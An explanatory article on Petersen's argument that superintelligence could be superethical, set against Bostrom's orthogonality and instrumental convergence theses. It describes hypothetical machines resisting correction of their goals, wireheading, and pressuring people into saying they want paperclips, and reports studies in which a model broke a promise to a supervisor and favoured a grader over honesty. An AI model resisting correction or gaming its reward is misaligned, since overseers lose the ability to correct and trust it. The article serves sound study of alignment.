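# Steve Petersen's argument that superintelligence could be superethical

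## The danger Petersen set out to answer, and the answer in outline

*Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) is an essay by the philosopher Steve Petersen on whether a machine far more intelligent than any human would also be ethical. Oxford University Press published it in 2017 in the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*. The essay is a reply to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a machine could well destroy humanity. Petersen argued that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allowed. In his view, a machine with any but the simplest goals would have to work out what its goals are, and in doing so it would come to take into account what others want. Petersen calls an agent "superethical" if it is as exceptional at ethical reasoning as a superintelligence is at reasoning generally.

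Petersen joined the philosophy department of Niagara University in 2006, and he studies how physical creatures, biological or artificial, can think better. His doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, "Belief-Desire Coherence" (Petersen's curriculum vitae, 2026), explains the essay's focus on coherence, meaning how a mind makes its beliefs and desires fit together.

### Goals, intelligence and Hume

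A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a further goal. Petersen gives the example of a machine built to make paperclips, which might want to mine a great deal of ore. It wants the ore only for the metal, and the metal only for the paperclips, which it wants for their own sake. The machine can easily judge an instrumental goal by checking whether pursuing it yields more paperclips. It has no such test for the paperclip goal itself, because that goal doesn't serve a further one.

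By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever those ends are. This definition leads easily to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) put forward in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, an agent at any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. A few combinations may be impossible. A very unintelligent system wouldn't have enough memory to hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent machine with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But the possible agents still include a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

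The thesis draws support from Hume, who held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason only discovers what is true and what causes what, and cannot move anyone to act unless they already have some desire. A merchant adds up an account correctly because he wants to pay a debt, and the arithmetic itself gives him no motive. Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." He thought a desire was unreasonable only when it rested on a false belief or when the agent chose means that would not work. Someone who got the facts and the means right could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger without making a mistake in reasoning. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could know everything without that knowledge giving it a reason to stop making paperclips.

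Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right, though. Even if some beliefs, such as those about what is morally good, can motivate an agent without any desire, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom also grants that there may be moral facts that every fully rational being would obey. He replies that a machine could fall short of full rationality in that sense and still be superb at achieving its goals, and that this ability is what makes it dangerous.

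The thesis still has opponents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation of intelligence from values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so the intelligence of evolved creatures includes values. That seems true, but Bostrom had already granted something close to it. He expected even an intelligent alien, if it had evolved, to care about things like food, injury and offspring. His thesis is about artificial minds that lack this history, and evidence about organisms applies to them only if there is reason to think an artificial intelligence must acquire its abilities in a similar way.

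A more useful complaint is that people draw too much from the thesis. It claims only that something is possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that writers slide from this bare possibility to the claim that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI, or even that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other. Petersen does not need to dispute the possibility, because his essay is about how likely an ethical superintelligence is.

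### The paperclip maximizer

The example that made the danger famous comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which predates the name of the thesis. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists any attempt to change that goal. It would turn first the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom's point was that even a well-meaning team could cause this by making a mistake in designing the goal system.

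Bostrom argues that a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips could still endanger people, because of what he calls instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals are useful for nearly any final goal, so we can expect a very intelligent agent to pursue them even if we don't know its final goal. The machine can make more paperclips if it continues to exist, improves its reasoning and technology, and acquires more matter and energy. It also has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals as they are, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. If someone tried to turn it into a lover of poetry, it would foresee that the change would lead to fewer paperclips, and so it would try to prevent it.

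Modest goals do not obviously remove the problem. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and using resources has no downside for it, it has no reason to stop. A machine's good behaviour is not much reassurance either. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi may cooperate with humans while cooperation brings it the most digits, and destroy them once it expects that to bring more.

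Humans are in the machine's way because they might try to switch it off or alter its goals, and because it could use their bodies and the land, air and energy they live on as material. *Instrumental Convergence* attributes the threat to indifference rather than malice. It appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, a supplement to a 2025 book on the same danger.

For all this to end in extinction, the machine must also be powerful enough to get its way. Bostrom relies on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Petersen traces to the statistician Jack Good in 1965. A machine about as intelligent as its designers could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until the result was as far beyond humans in intelligence as humans are beyond mice. The first machine to reach that level might have no rival able to restrain it. In a newspaper article, *Time for a timeout on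 'horrors' of A(lien) I(ntelligence)*, Petersen (2023) reduced Bostrom's case to three claims: AI will probably improve itself until it far surpasses human science and technology; after that, humans will have basically no say in what happens; and it is very hard to make sure that such an AI has our true interests at heart. The 2016 essay disputes only the third.

Some philosophers doubt one part of the threat argument, that power (the ability to get what one wants, whatever that is) is a convergent goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tested the idea by treating an agent's final goals as if they had been drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asking which choices most such agents would make. Tarsney found at least an element of truth in the idea. But in many situations nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power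 without knowing what it wants, and then the general tendency to seek power can't be used to predict its choice. The tendency is more predictive when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the case Bostrom had in mind. Tarsney also makes clear that the threat argument relies heavily on orthogonality, because if great intelligence guaranteed concern for human welfare, nobody would need to worry about a very intelligent machine seeking power by default. Petersen also argues for a link between intelligence and concern for human welfare, but one weaker than a guarantee.

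### Petersen's argument step by step

Petersen plays devil's advocate and builds his case as far as he can from claims that Bostrom accepts. He starts by observing that "maximize paperclips" is a much vaguer instruction than it looks. Someone or something has to decide whether staples count, and settle many questions like it, before a machine can start making as many paperclips as possible. The rest of his argument is about how a machine would settle them.

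1. Typical final goals leave too much open. Bostrom's own examples of machines that satisfy the letter of an instruction and defeat its purpose show as much: told to make people smile, a superintelligence might paralyse their facial muscles.
2. A machine has to learn goals of this kind, since no programmer can write out every detail in advance. Bostrom's proposals for giving a superintelligence human values all involve learning.
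3. The best way to learn a final goal is to seek coherence, adjusting beliefs and goals together until they support one another. Petersen finds this in the method of value learning that Bostrom favours.
4. Coherence in practical reasoning demands consistency with the goals the agent will have in the future. This is Petersen's use of goal-content integrity.
5. That consistency covers all of the agent's successors, meaning its later selves and also its copies and descendants. Bostrom had suggested that for software it may make more sense to count agents by the goals they share than by bodies or memories.
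6. The same consistency extends backwards, to the agent's predecessors and what they intended. A machine's human designers are among its predecessors.
7. An agent that respects so wide an array of goals in forming its own is reasoning ethically.

If all seven are true, a superintelligence that has to learn a complex goal will largely respect humans' shared intentions for it, and its intelligence will make it extraordinarily good at doing so.

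Petersen credits the first five premises to Bostrom and calls the sixth his own addition. He states the seventh conditionally, saying that the conclusion follows to the extent that one thinks respecting so many goals simply is ethical reasoning. Borrowing premises is an attractive strategy because Bostrom cannot reject them without giving up something he has said. But Bostrom uses goal-content integrity to explain why a paperclip maximizer would fight off anyone who tried to correct it, while Petersen uses it to tie the machine to other agents. Petersen's use works only if the machine is still finding out what its goal is, rather than protecting a settled goal. The argument therefore does not apply to a machine whose goal is so simple that it has nothing to learn, and Petersen says that with such machines "we would still be in serious trouble".

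### About thirty per cent

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be superethical at about 30%, though he did not calculate the figure. Each claim in the argument seemed plausible to him, but he recognized that they are much less likely to all be true than any one of them is.

It is easy to underestimate how quickly this happens. Take the seven steps above, add as an eighth the assumption that no superintelligence will have a simple goal, and suppose that each has an 86% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are true is 0.86 multiplied by itself eight times over:

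0.86⁸ ≈ 0.30

If each step had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true would be about 66%. At 80% each, it would be only about 17%. These figures are illustrative and not Petersen's, and they are crude. The steps are hardly independent, since anyone who agrees that goals are vague will more readily agree that a machine must learn them, and this would probably raise the total. A superintelligence might also turn out ethical for a reason unrelated to this argument, so the conclusion could be true even if one of the steps is false.

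The remaining 70% covers every case in which ethics does not come automatically with intelligence, including those in which the designers succeed in building it in, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Petersen would have given his view better odds before he read Bostrom's book, and he guessed that Bostrom would give it much worse ones. He admitted that leaving the opposing view 70% probable is no triumph by philosophy's standards, and he has since come to believe that Bostrom had already answered his objections.

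Even so, Petersen thought that 30% was enough to change significantly how people should spend money. He agreed with Bostrom that the problem deserved serious work at once. But donors in the effective altruism movement, who try to give where the evidence shows a gift will do the most good, were moving money into AI safety that would otherwise have gone to saving people from starvation. Too much caution would also do harm if it delayed a friendly superintelligence that could help end famine or cancer.

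It is less clear than Petersen suggests how much difference the 30% should make. Suppose safety work is wasted if a superintelligence would have been ethical without it. A donor who had put the chance of that at zero and now accepts Petersen's figure should expect each dollar to do about 70% of the good they previously expected. That could lead a donor who had thought AI safety only slightly better than famine relief to switch to famine relief. A donor who had thought it ten times better would still think it seven times better and would give to the same cause.

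## How a machine could learn its own final goal

The instruction to "maximize paperclips" leaves open what counts as a paperclip. Petersen asks about staples, C-clamps and clips that exist only in a computer simulation. It is also unclear whether to count a clip 20 nanometres long, which could not hold any paper, or one made of wire so weak that it would snap as soon as anyone used it. Scanning a sample clip and asking for "things like this" doesn't solve the problem, because the request doesn't specify whether the machine should copy the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

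People would not care much about most of the machine's answers about what counts as a paperclip, but they would care a great deal about whether a clip counts if nobody could ever use it. Nobody could if the machine had already turned the paper and the people into clips. Petersen says the machine is considerably less threatening if a clip must have some chance of being useful. It could still be dangerous, since it could keep a few miserable people alive to clip paper.

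### Hume's dilemma

No programmer can answer every such question in advance, so the machine must learn what its goal is. Machines routinely learn instrumental goals. The chess program AlphaZero played against itself for a few hours and learned to give more weight to its queen than to its knights, because keeping the queen usually helped it win. It learned by the standard of winning, so it would still give up the queen to win a game.

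A final goal cannot be judged by a further standard of this kind. Suppose the machine revises its paperclip goal. If it has a reason, the old goal must have failed by some standard the machine already had, and that standard was its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary, as if a cosmic ray had altered a brain, and does not count as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma because it supports Hume's view that reason cannot change what someone ultimately wants.

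Yet people do seem to learn what they ultimately want. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, the miser Ebenezer Scrooge comes to care more about good cheer than about money, and readers think he has improved. He may have gained a better final goal, or he may have wanted happiness all along and found a better way to get it. But "happiness" is so vague that it is hard to tell working out what it consists of from finding the means to it.

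Specificationism is the view that practical reasoning includes making vague final goals more precise, as well as finding means to them. Petersen uses it to answer the dilemma. Making a goal more precise requires a standard, and he proposes overall coherence, which he considers substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. A definition of "paperclip" that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres fails by this standard, whatever the machine's goals are. Beliefs can also rule out goals, since a machine cannot coherently aim to make clips from a material it believes does not exist. Goals also affect beliefs, because a machine that aims to make light, strong clips has a reason to study materials science.

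In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) compares coherence reasoning to planning the tables at a wedding. The planner scores each pair of guests by how well they would get on and looks for the seating plan with the highest total. Two old friends may end up apart because separating them raises the total. Computer scientists call this a weighted constraint satisfaction problem, and the philosopher Paul Thagard has used it as a model of coherence in general. In a mind, the "guests" are beliefs and possible goals, and the scores measure how strongly they support or conflict with one another. There are only three ways to seat four guests at two tables for two, but more than 10⁸⁵ ways to seat 100 guests at ten tables of ten. Finding the best arrangement quickly becomes impractical as the number of guests grows, so even a superintelligence would have to settle for a good approximation.

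Coherence alone doesn't settle the most important question, though. Making as many paperclips as possible and making as many usable paperclips as possible are both consistent goals. The choice between them depends on what else the machine believes and wants, such as a belief about why anyone asked for paperclips, together with some tendency to care about the reason.

### A formula for learning values

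Bostrom's preferred method of value learning, which he adapted from a 2011 proposal by the AI researcher Daniel Dewey, puts uncertainty about goals into mathematical form. A utility function Uᵢ gives each possible world w a score for how good it is. The machine does not know which utility function is the right one. It judges the candidates by a fixed standard, the value criterion ν, and ν(Uᵢ) is the statement that Uᵢ meets this standard. The machine then estimates the value of a world as

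Û(w) = Σ Uᵢ(w) · P(ν(Uᵢ) | w)

where P(ν(Uᵢ) | w) is the probability that Uᵢ is the right utility function if w is the actual world. Each candidate's score counts in proportion to how likely the candidate is to be right.

Suppose there are two candidates and two worlds, with the following scores. The numbers are an illustration and not Petersen's.

| | U₁: every clip counts | U₂: only usable clips count |
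|---|---|---|
| World A: many clips, no people | 100 | 0 |
| World B: fewer clips, people survive | 10 | 60 |

If p is the machine's credence that U₁ is right, and is the same in both worlds, then

Û(A) = 100p

Û(B) = 10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p

The machine prefers world A only if 150p is greater than 60, which means p must exceed 0.4. A machine with a credence of 0.3 would value world A at 30 and world B at 45, so it would choose world B and leave people alive, even though it had not yet worked out what a paperclip is.

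This protection is fragile because it depends on how the two sets of scores compare. Multiplying all of U₁'s scores by ten would not change how U₁ ranks the worlds, but the machine would then prefer world A at any credence above about 0.06. So the designers would need a sensible way to put rival goals on one scale. Bostrom himself called the method "wildly computationally intractable", and Petersen adds that nobody knows how to write a detailed value criterion or how the machine should update its probabilities.

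Petersen still counts the method as coherence reasoning, because the machine uses its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide what to find out. The description fits only loosely, because coherence reasoning is supposed to leave everything open to revision, and this machine never revises its value criterion.

### Whether the value criterion is the real goal

The value criterion seems to bring back Hume's dilemma. The machine may revise its judgments of the candidate goals, but the standard it uses looks like a final goal that it never learned. Bostrom accepted this, holding that the final goal stays the same and learning changes only the machine's beliefs about it.

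Petersen replied in 2020 that this is learning in the sense that matters, provided the machine doesn't know at first what its goal requires. He used an example of Bostrom's, in which a machine's goal is to realize as fully as possible the values that someone has described in an envelope. The goal never changes, but the machine has to find out what those values are, perhaps by studying Bostrom and guessing what he would have written. In the meantime it has little reason to harm anyone, because it would consider it fairly likely that doing so goes against what is in the envelope. Inverse reinforcement learning works similarly. The machine's fixed goal might be to do what humans would find most rewarding, and it works out what that is by watching how they behave.

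Petersen also had to explain what settles a conflict between beliefs and goals when each can change the other. He answered that coherence is the ultimate "umpire", and that one could call maximal coherence the agent's "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal". This gives up part of the 2016 essay's answer to the dilemma, which was that coherence is too formal to be a goal. Petersen also granted that no agent could pursue coherence for its own sake. An agent has to start with something to make coherent, such as a desire for food or for images of paperclips.

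The dilemma remains, but it weakens Petersen's argument less than it first seemed to. The argument requires a machine that is still finding out what its goal requires, and it can do that while its value criterion stays fixed. But the designers then have to choose the criterion well. The envelope makes the machine cautious only because Bostrom probably wrote something kind. An envelope from someone who may well have written "maximize paperclips" would offer much less protection.

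### How the machine could cheat

In reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward signal and learns to act in ways that increase it. It might find an easier way to do this than the one its designers intended. For example, if it gets its reward when its camera shows a huge pile of paperclips, it could tape a photograph of such a pile in front of the lens or feed the image directly into its own circuits. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments that used electric current to stimulate the reward centres of mouse brains.

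Bostrom preferred machines that score the state of the world instead of their own sensory input. Such a machine would gain nothing by looking at a picture of paperclips, because it scores a world with only the picture lower than a world with real paperclips. Petersen doubted that this removes the problem. No machine can track every particle in the world, so it must learn which features to ignore. A machine that learns to simplify the world to reach its goals more efficiently could easily start simplifying it in ways that only make the goals look achieved.

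If the machine can also revise its goals, it can cheat by changing its desires to suit the facts, as when someone who cannot reach the grapes decides they never wanted them. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, which changes beliefs to suit desires.

The paperclip example shows how this could happen. Suppose the value criterion is to do whatever people say they want, and the machine's credence in U₁ is 0.3. It could create a version of world A in which it first pressures people into saying that they want clips no matter what, and then turns them into clips. If its credence in U₁ given that world is 0.9, the formula gives the world a value of 90, twice the value of world B. Bostrom's envelope is safer in this respect, because pressure can't change what he has already written. Petersen cites work by the computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who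 showed that one standard kind of value learner would have an incentive to steer its evidence towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. They proposed a fix but worried about how generally it would work.

Coherence does not clearly rule this out either. Giving up a desire for something unattainable can be sensible or self-deceptive, and either way it makes the person's beliefs and desires more coherent.

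### Blending simple goals into a complex one

Petersen proposed in 2020 that a machine be given many simple goals and left to work out a complex one that makes sense of them together. He calls such a machine miktotelic, from the Greek for "blended" and "goal". If a paperclip-making machine is rewarded only for what its camera shows, a photograph of paperclips would satisfy it. If it is also rewarded for the feel of wire passing through it and the tinkling of clips landing on a pile, it becomes more plausible that its goal is to make paperclips. Petersen compares this with a frog that snaps at any small dark thing crossing its field of vision. We can't tell whether the frog is after flies or just dark spots, but if it also relied on smell, hearing and warmth, fewer descriptions of its goal would fit its behavior.

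Petersen illustrates the blending with Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia and taking a job at Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored and weighed ten objectives, then acted for a week as if they had decided, to see how they slept. Petersen imagines a simpler version with three objectives.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
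| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Columbia's scores add up to 20 and Harvard's to 19, although Harvard is better on two of the three objectives. Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. People worry over such choices because they think one balance would be better for them than another. Petersen infers that the simpler values add up to a further, complex one, something like happiness. The inference is not secure, because the worry shows only that people believe there is a right balance, and they could be wrong.

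For a machine, he suggests rules more complicated than weights, such as a steep penalty whenever one reward stays too low for too long, so that a lot of one reward cannot make up for the lack of another. Designers who wanted a machine to promote happiness might reward it for smiles, laughter, people's own reports, an absence of coercion and certain brain scan results. The machine might then have to theorize about how to balance these, and so arrive at the idea that one thing, happiness, lies behind them all.

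Petersen says only that this may happen. He calls the most obvious obstacle the "recipe problem", which is that nobody knows which simple goals, in what mixture, would produce a friendly complex one. Cooks can improve a recipe by trial and error, but after one failure with a superintelligence there would probably be no chance to try again. In the 2016 essay he had also conceded that multiple rewards are less likely to help if the machine can redesign itself and short-circuit the reward internally.

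### Training on many signals in practice

AI developers combine descriptions of good behaviour with many rewards, though they do not use Bostrom's formula. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec, both of which describe at length, in ordinary language, how the models should behave. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Language models gain some grasp of words such as "fair" from human text. This eases Bostrom's worry that no programming language contains a term for happiness, although a model can understand fairness without having it as a goal.

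One encouraging result comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on realistic conversations designed to reward 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 subject areas, and each came with its own criteria for a good answer. They made up only 5% of the training. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, this one did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. It did better by a statistically significant margin on 30 tests and worse by such a margin on three. Even when the added conversations were all about health, the model improved on tests of deception and of cheating at programming tasks. Rewarding particular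 kinds of good behaviour led to better behaviour elsewhere, which is roughly what Petersen would hope for.

A model may also score well because it does what it predicts the grader will reward, rather than what its developers intended. Researchers call this reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward by doing something the designers did not intend. A model that could cheat on a programming test, but doesn't because it predicts that the grader would notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. Its behaviour looks fine as long as it predicts that a competent grader is watching.

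In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research found a way to tell the two explanations apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted, but not how an AI behaves. Behaviour that follows the grader's supposed wishes when they conflict with the leadership's is evidence of reward-seeking.

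In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the test mainly showed that it would become honest if it thought honesty would be rewarded.

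The researchers also tested trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. On one trivial preference, another model's average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to cheat on programming tests.

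The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Either reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, or the method does not always detect it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that it would be hard to distinguish these explanations in a new model.

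Rewarding a wider variety of tasks may even make the problem worse. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates how training can spread a trait that nobody chose to reward. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. Guessing what the grader wants could spread in the same way, because it often accompanies high scores.

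*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to explore when this would happen, and hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of training among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind earns rewards in about 1% of the training, while guessing what the grader will reward can earn them in all of it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers checked it against several models and training methods. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis about diverse training.

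If it is right, the miktotelic proposal faces a serious difficulty. Petersen hoped that a machine with many different rewards would look for a single goal that explains them all, but the grader's approval also explains them all. Sincerely trying to do what the developers intended works across many tasks too, so variety does not favour reward-seeking as long as the grader makes no mistakes. When the grader does make mistakes, reward-seeking earns the higher score. A machine with Bostrom's envelope would treat a mistaken score as bad evidence about its goal and try to discount it, but a reward-seeker would have no reason to, because the score is its goal.

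## From a coherent goal to concern for the goals of others

Some philosophers think a machine would already be ethical if it learned its final goal without cheating and its beliefs and goals fit together. According to a tradition that goes back to Kant, and that Christine Korsgaard defended in 1996, anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting in the world must accept morality. If that is right, and if intelligence requires coherence, then every superintelligence will be ethical. Because this view is so controversial, Petersen doesn't rely on it. He cites Allan Gibbard's reply to Korsgaard that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximize suffering.

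The philosopher Sharon Street accepts the same possibility. In her view, something is a reason for an agent if the judgment that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgments about reasons. Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that an ideally coherent Caligula could then have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun. Humans mostly have similar reasons because their shared nature starts them from similar values. A machine would not start from those values unless someone gave them to it.

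Traditional utilitarianism is very coherent because a single principle, roughly to maximize the good, settles every conflict within it. The goal of maximizing paperclips also settles every conflict, once "paperclip" is defined. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* points out that a theory can be coherent in this sense without yielding a single intuitively attractive moral judgment.

So besides coherence, Petersen's argument needs beliefs about personal identity, meaning what makes someone the same agent over time. He is confident that any superintelligence will have these beliefs, and he argues that a coherent reasoner who has them will behave ethically.

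### At war with Tuesday

The argument begins with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, and he has no false beliefs that would explain the choice. Parfit calls this Future Tuesday Indifference and considers it irrational. If he is right, some final goals are irrational, and making paperclips at the expense of every conscious creature might be one of them.

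Bostrom replied, much as he did about moral facts, that such a man could be superb at achieving his goals without being fully rational. Petersen objects that this reply requires a sharp distinction between choosing goals and choosing means, and that the distinction becomes unclear when an agent has to work out what a vague goal requires. He also argues that the man would be a poor planner even by Bostrom's standard.

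Petersen borrows Hortense, a character of Street's who has the same indifference. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself. She might hire thugs to drag her to the appointment, but her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. She could avoid all this by paying for the anaesthetic, but then she would be acting like everyone else. Petersen says Hortense seems to change her final goals twice a week. That violates goal-content integrity, so she is irrational by Bostrom's own standard.

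This is too hard on Hortense. She can't stop her goals from changing, and hiring thugs is a sensible way to serve the goals she has on Monday. Bostrom also lists cases in which an intelligent agent would change its final goals on purpose. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it, or drop part of a goal if storing it takes more resources than its likely importance justifies. He also doesn't think every inconsistency is worth removing. A bookmaker can exploit someone with inconsistent beliefs by offering bets that together guarantee a loss, but an agent that never bets may lose very little. Still, Hortense's conflict does her a lot of harm, and she would do better if her later selves cooperated with her, which is nearly all Petersen needs at this stage.

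A more serious difficulty is that Street was defending Future Tuesday Indifference, and Hortense is only one way to imagine it. Street also describes a man, Indy, whose psychology changes every seven days. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk. He doesn't dread Tuesday's pain beforehand or regret it afterwards, so his selves never conflict. Petersen concedes in a footnote that Indy is coherent, because he avoids the same thing every day of the week, the distress that pain normally causes.

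In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Richard Chappell (2009) objects that Indy has been made too reasonable to be a fair test. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain no longer bothered him, so Tuesday's pain is a different experience for him. Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, with a trick that prevents him from detaching himself, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he picks Tuesday, his preference seems as irrational as Parfit thought.

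Even if Chappell is right, an irrational preference can be consistent. Someone who picks the Tuesday suffering and stands by the choice all week has no conflict between his earlier and later selves. It is also hard to explain what makes a preference about time irrational. People commonly want good experiences soon and want their suffering to be in the past, and Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to explain why only some such preferences are justified. Consistency over time rules out Hortense's way of living, but it doesn't rule out Caligula's or that of a machine that always wants paperclips.

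### Threads instead of persons

Humans rarely face a predicament like Hortense's, although Petersen suggests that procrastination is a mild case. Such puzzles about identity would arise constantly for software, because a program can move to another computer, make exact copies of itself, swap memories with other programs and download new skills. Bostrom thought a population of such programs might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He used the term "teleological thread" for a series of processes that can count as one agent because they share a goal. A paperclip maximizer of this kind would not care whether it made the clips or a copy did.

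Petersen uses "successor" for any later self, copy or descendant in the same thread. A machine that plans far ahead would see no real difference between a future self carrying out its goal and a descendant doing so. Petersen thinks this takes it much of the way to being ethical, because a central challenge of ethics is to see others as on a par with oneself. Thomas Nagel and Parfit had earlier tried to extend people's concern for their own future to other people.

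The usual objection to this is that I am compensated if I give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year, but not if I give it up for a stranger. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and saw no way to prove that it should not also be fundamental to what an individual rationally aims at. Petersen replies that copying software would show vividly that there is no sharp line between persons. If the original matters morally, so does the copy, and there may be no fact about which of them made yesterday's plans.

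But two things can differ greatly without a sharp line between them, as noon and midnight do. Imagine a series of agents that runs from the machine, through copies that each differ slightly from the last, to an ordinary human. Suppose the machine's concern falls by 10% at each step. No step marks a boundary, but the machine's concern for an agent 50 steps away is only about 0.5% of its concern for itself. The machine would also have a reason to care less about copies that differ more from it, since they are less likely to make paperclips.

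Sidgwick's objection applies best to an agent that pursues its own good. A paperclip maximizer wants clips and doesn't mind who makes them, so it has no use for compensation. But being impartial about who does the work is different from caring what others want. A million copies of the maximizer could sacrifice themselves for one another without hesitation and still have no concern for anyone outside the thread.

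Sharing a goal may not be enough to make two agents one. *Asymmetric Personal Identity* considers a man called Mitty whose nighttime self fights crime, which is what his daytime self most wants to do. Yet Nighttime Mitty's exploits seem to do Daytime Mitty no good at all. Judged by whether one's future is now good or bad news for the other, they are different people. A teleological thread therefore looks more like a team with a common purpose than a single person.

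### Looking back to the designers

Petersen extends the thread into the past, a step he calls his own addition. A machine directs its successors towards its goals, and it must recognize that its predecessors directed it towards theirs. Those predecessors include its human designers, since beings made of flesh can share a goal with a machine. The machine can guess why people would want more paperclips and when they would stop wanting them. If its goal has to be recognizably part of the same thread as its designers' goals, it will settle on making useful paperclips.

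Goal-content integrity doesn't directly support this, because the reason behind it concerns only the future. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. On a simple account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. A machine makes success more likely by passing its goal to its successors, but usually not by replacing that goal with a predecessor's. Dung makes the general point in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that if a machine changes its goal, it will probably achieve less of its original goal.

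Petersen's best reply is that his machine has no settled goal to give up, and that the intentions of the people who wrote its instruction are evidence about what the instruction requires. Consider again the machine that must choose between world A, with many clips and no people, and world B, with fewer clips and living people. With the scores used earlier, it chooses world A only if its credence that every clip counts is above 0.4. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and then reads emails in which the designers complain that they have nothing to hold their papers together. If such emails are nine times as likely when only usable clips count, its credence that every clip counts becomes

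0.5 / (0.5 + 9 × 0.5) = 0.1

and it chooses world B.

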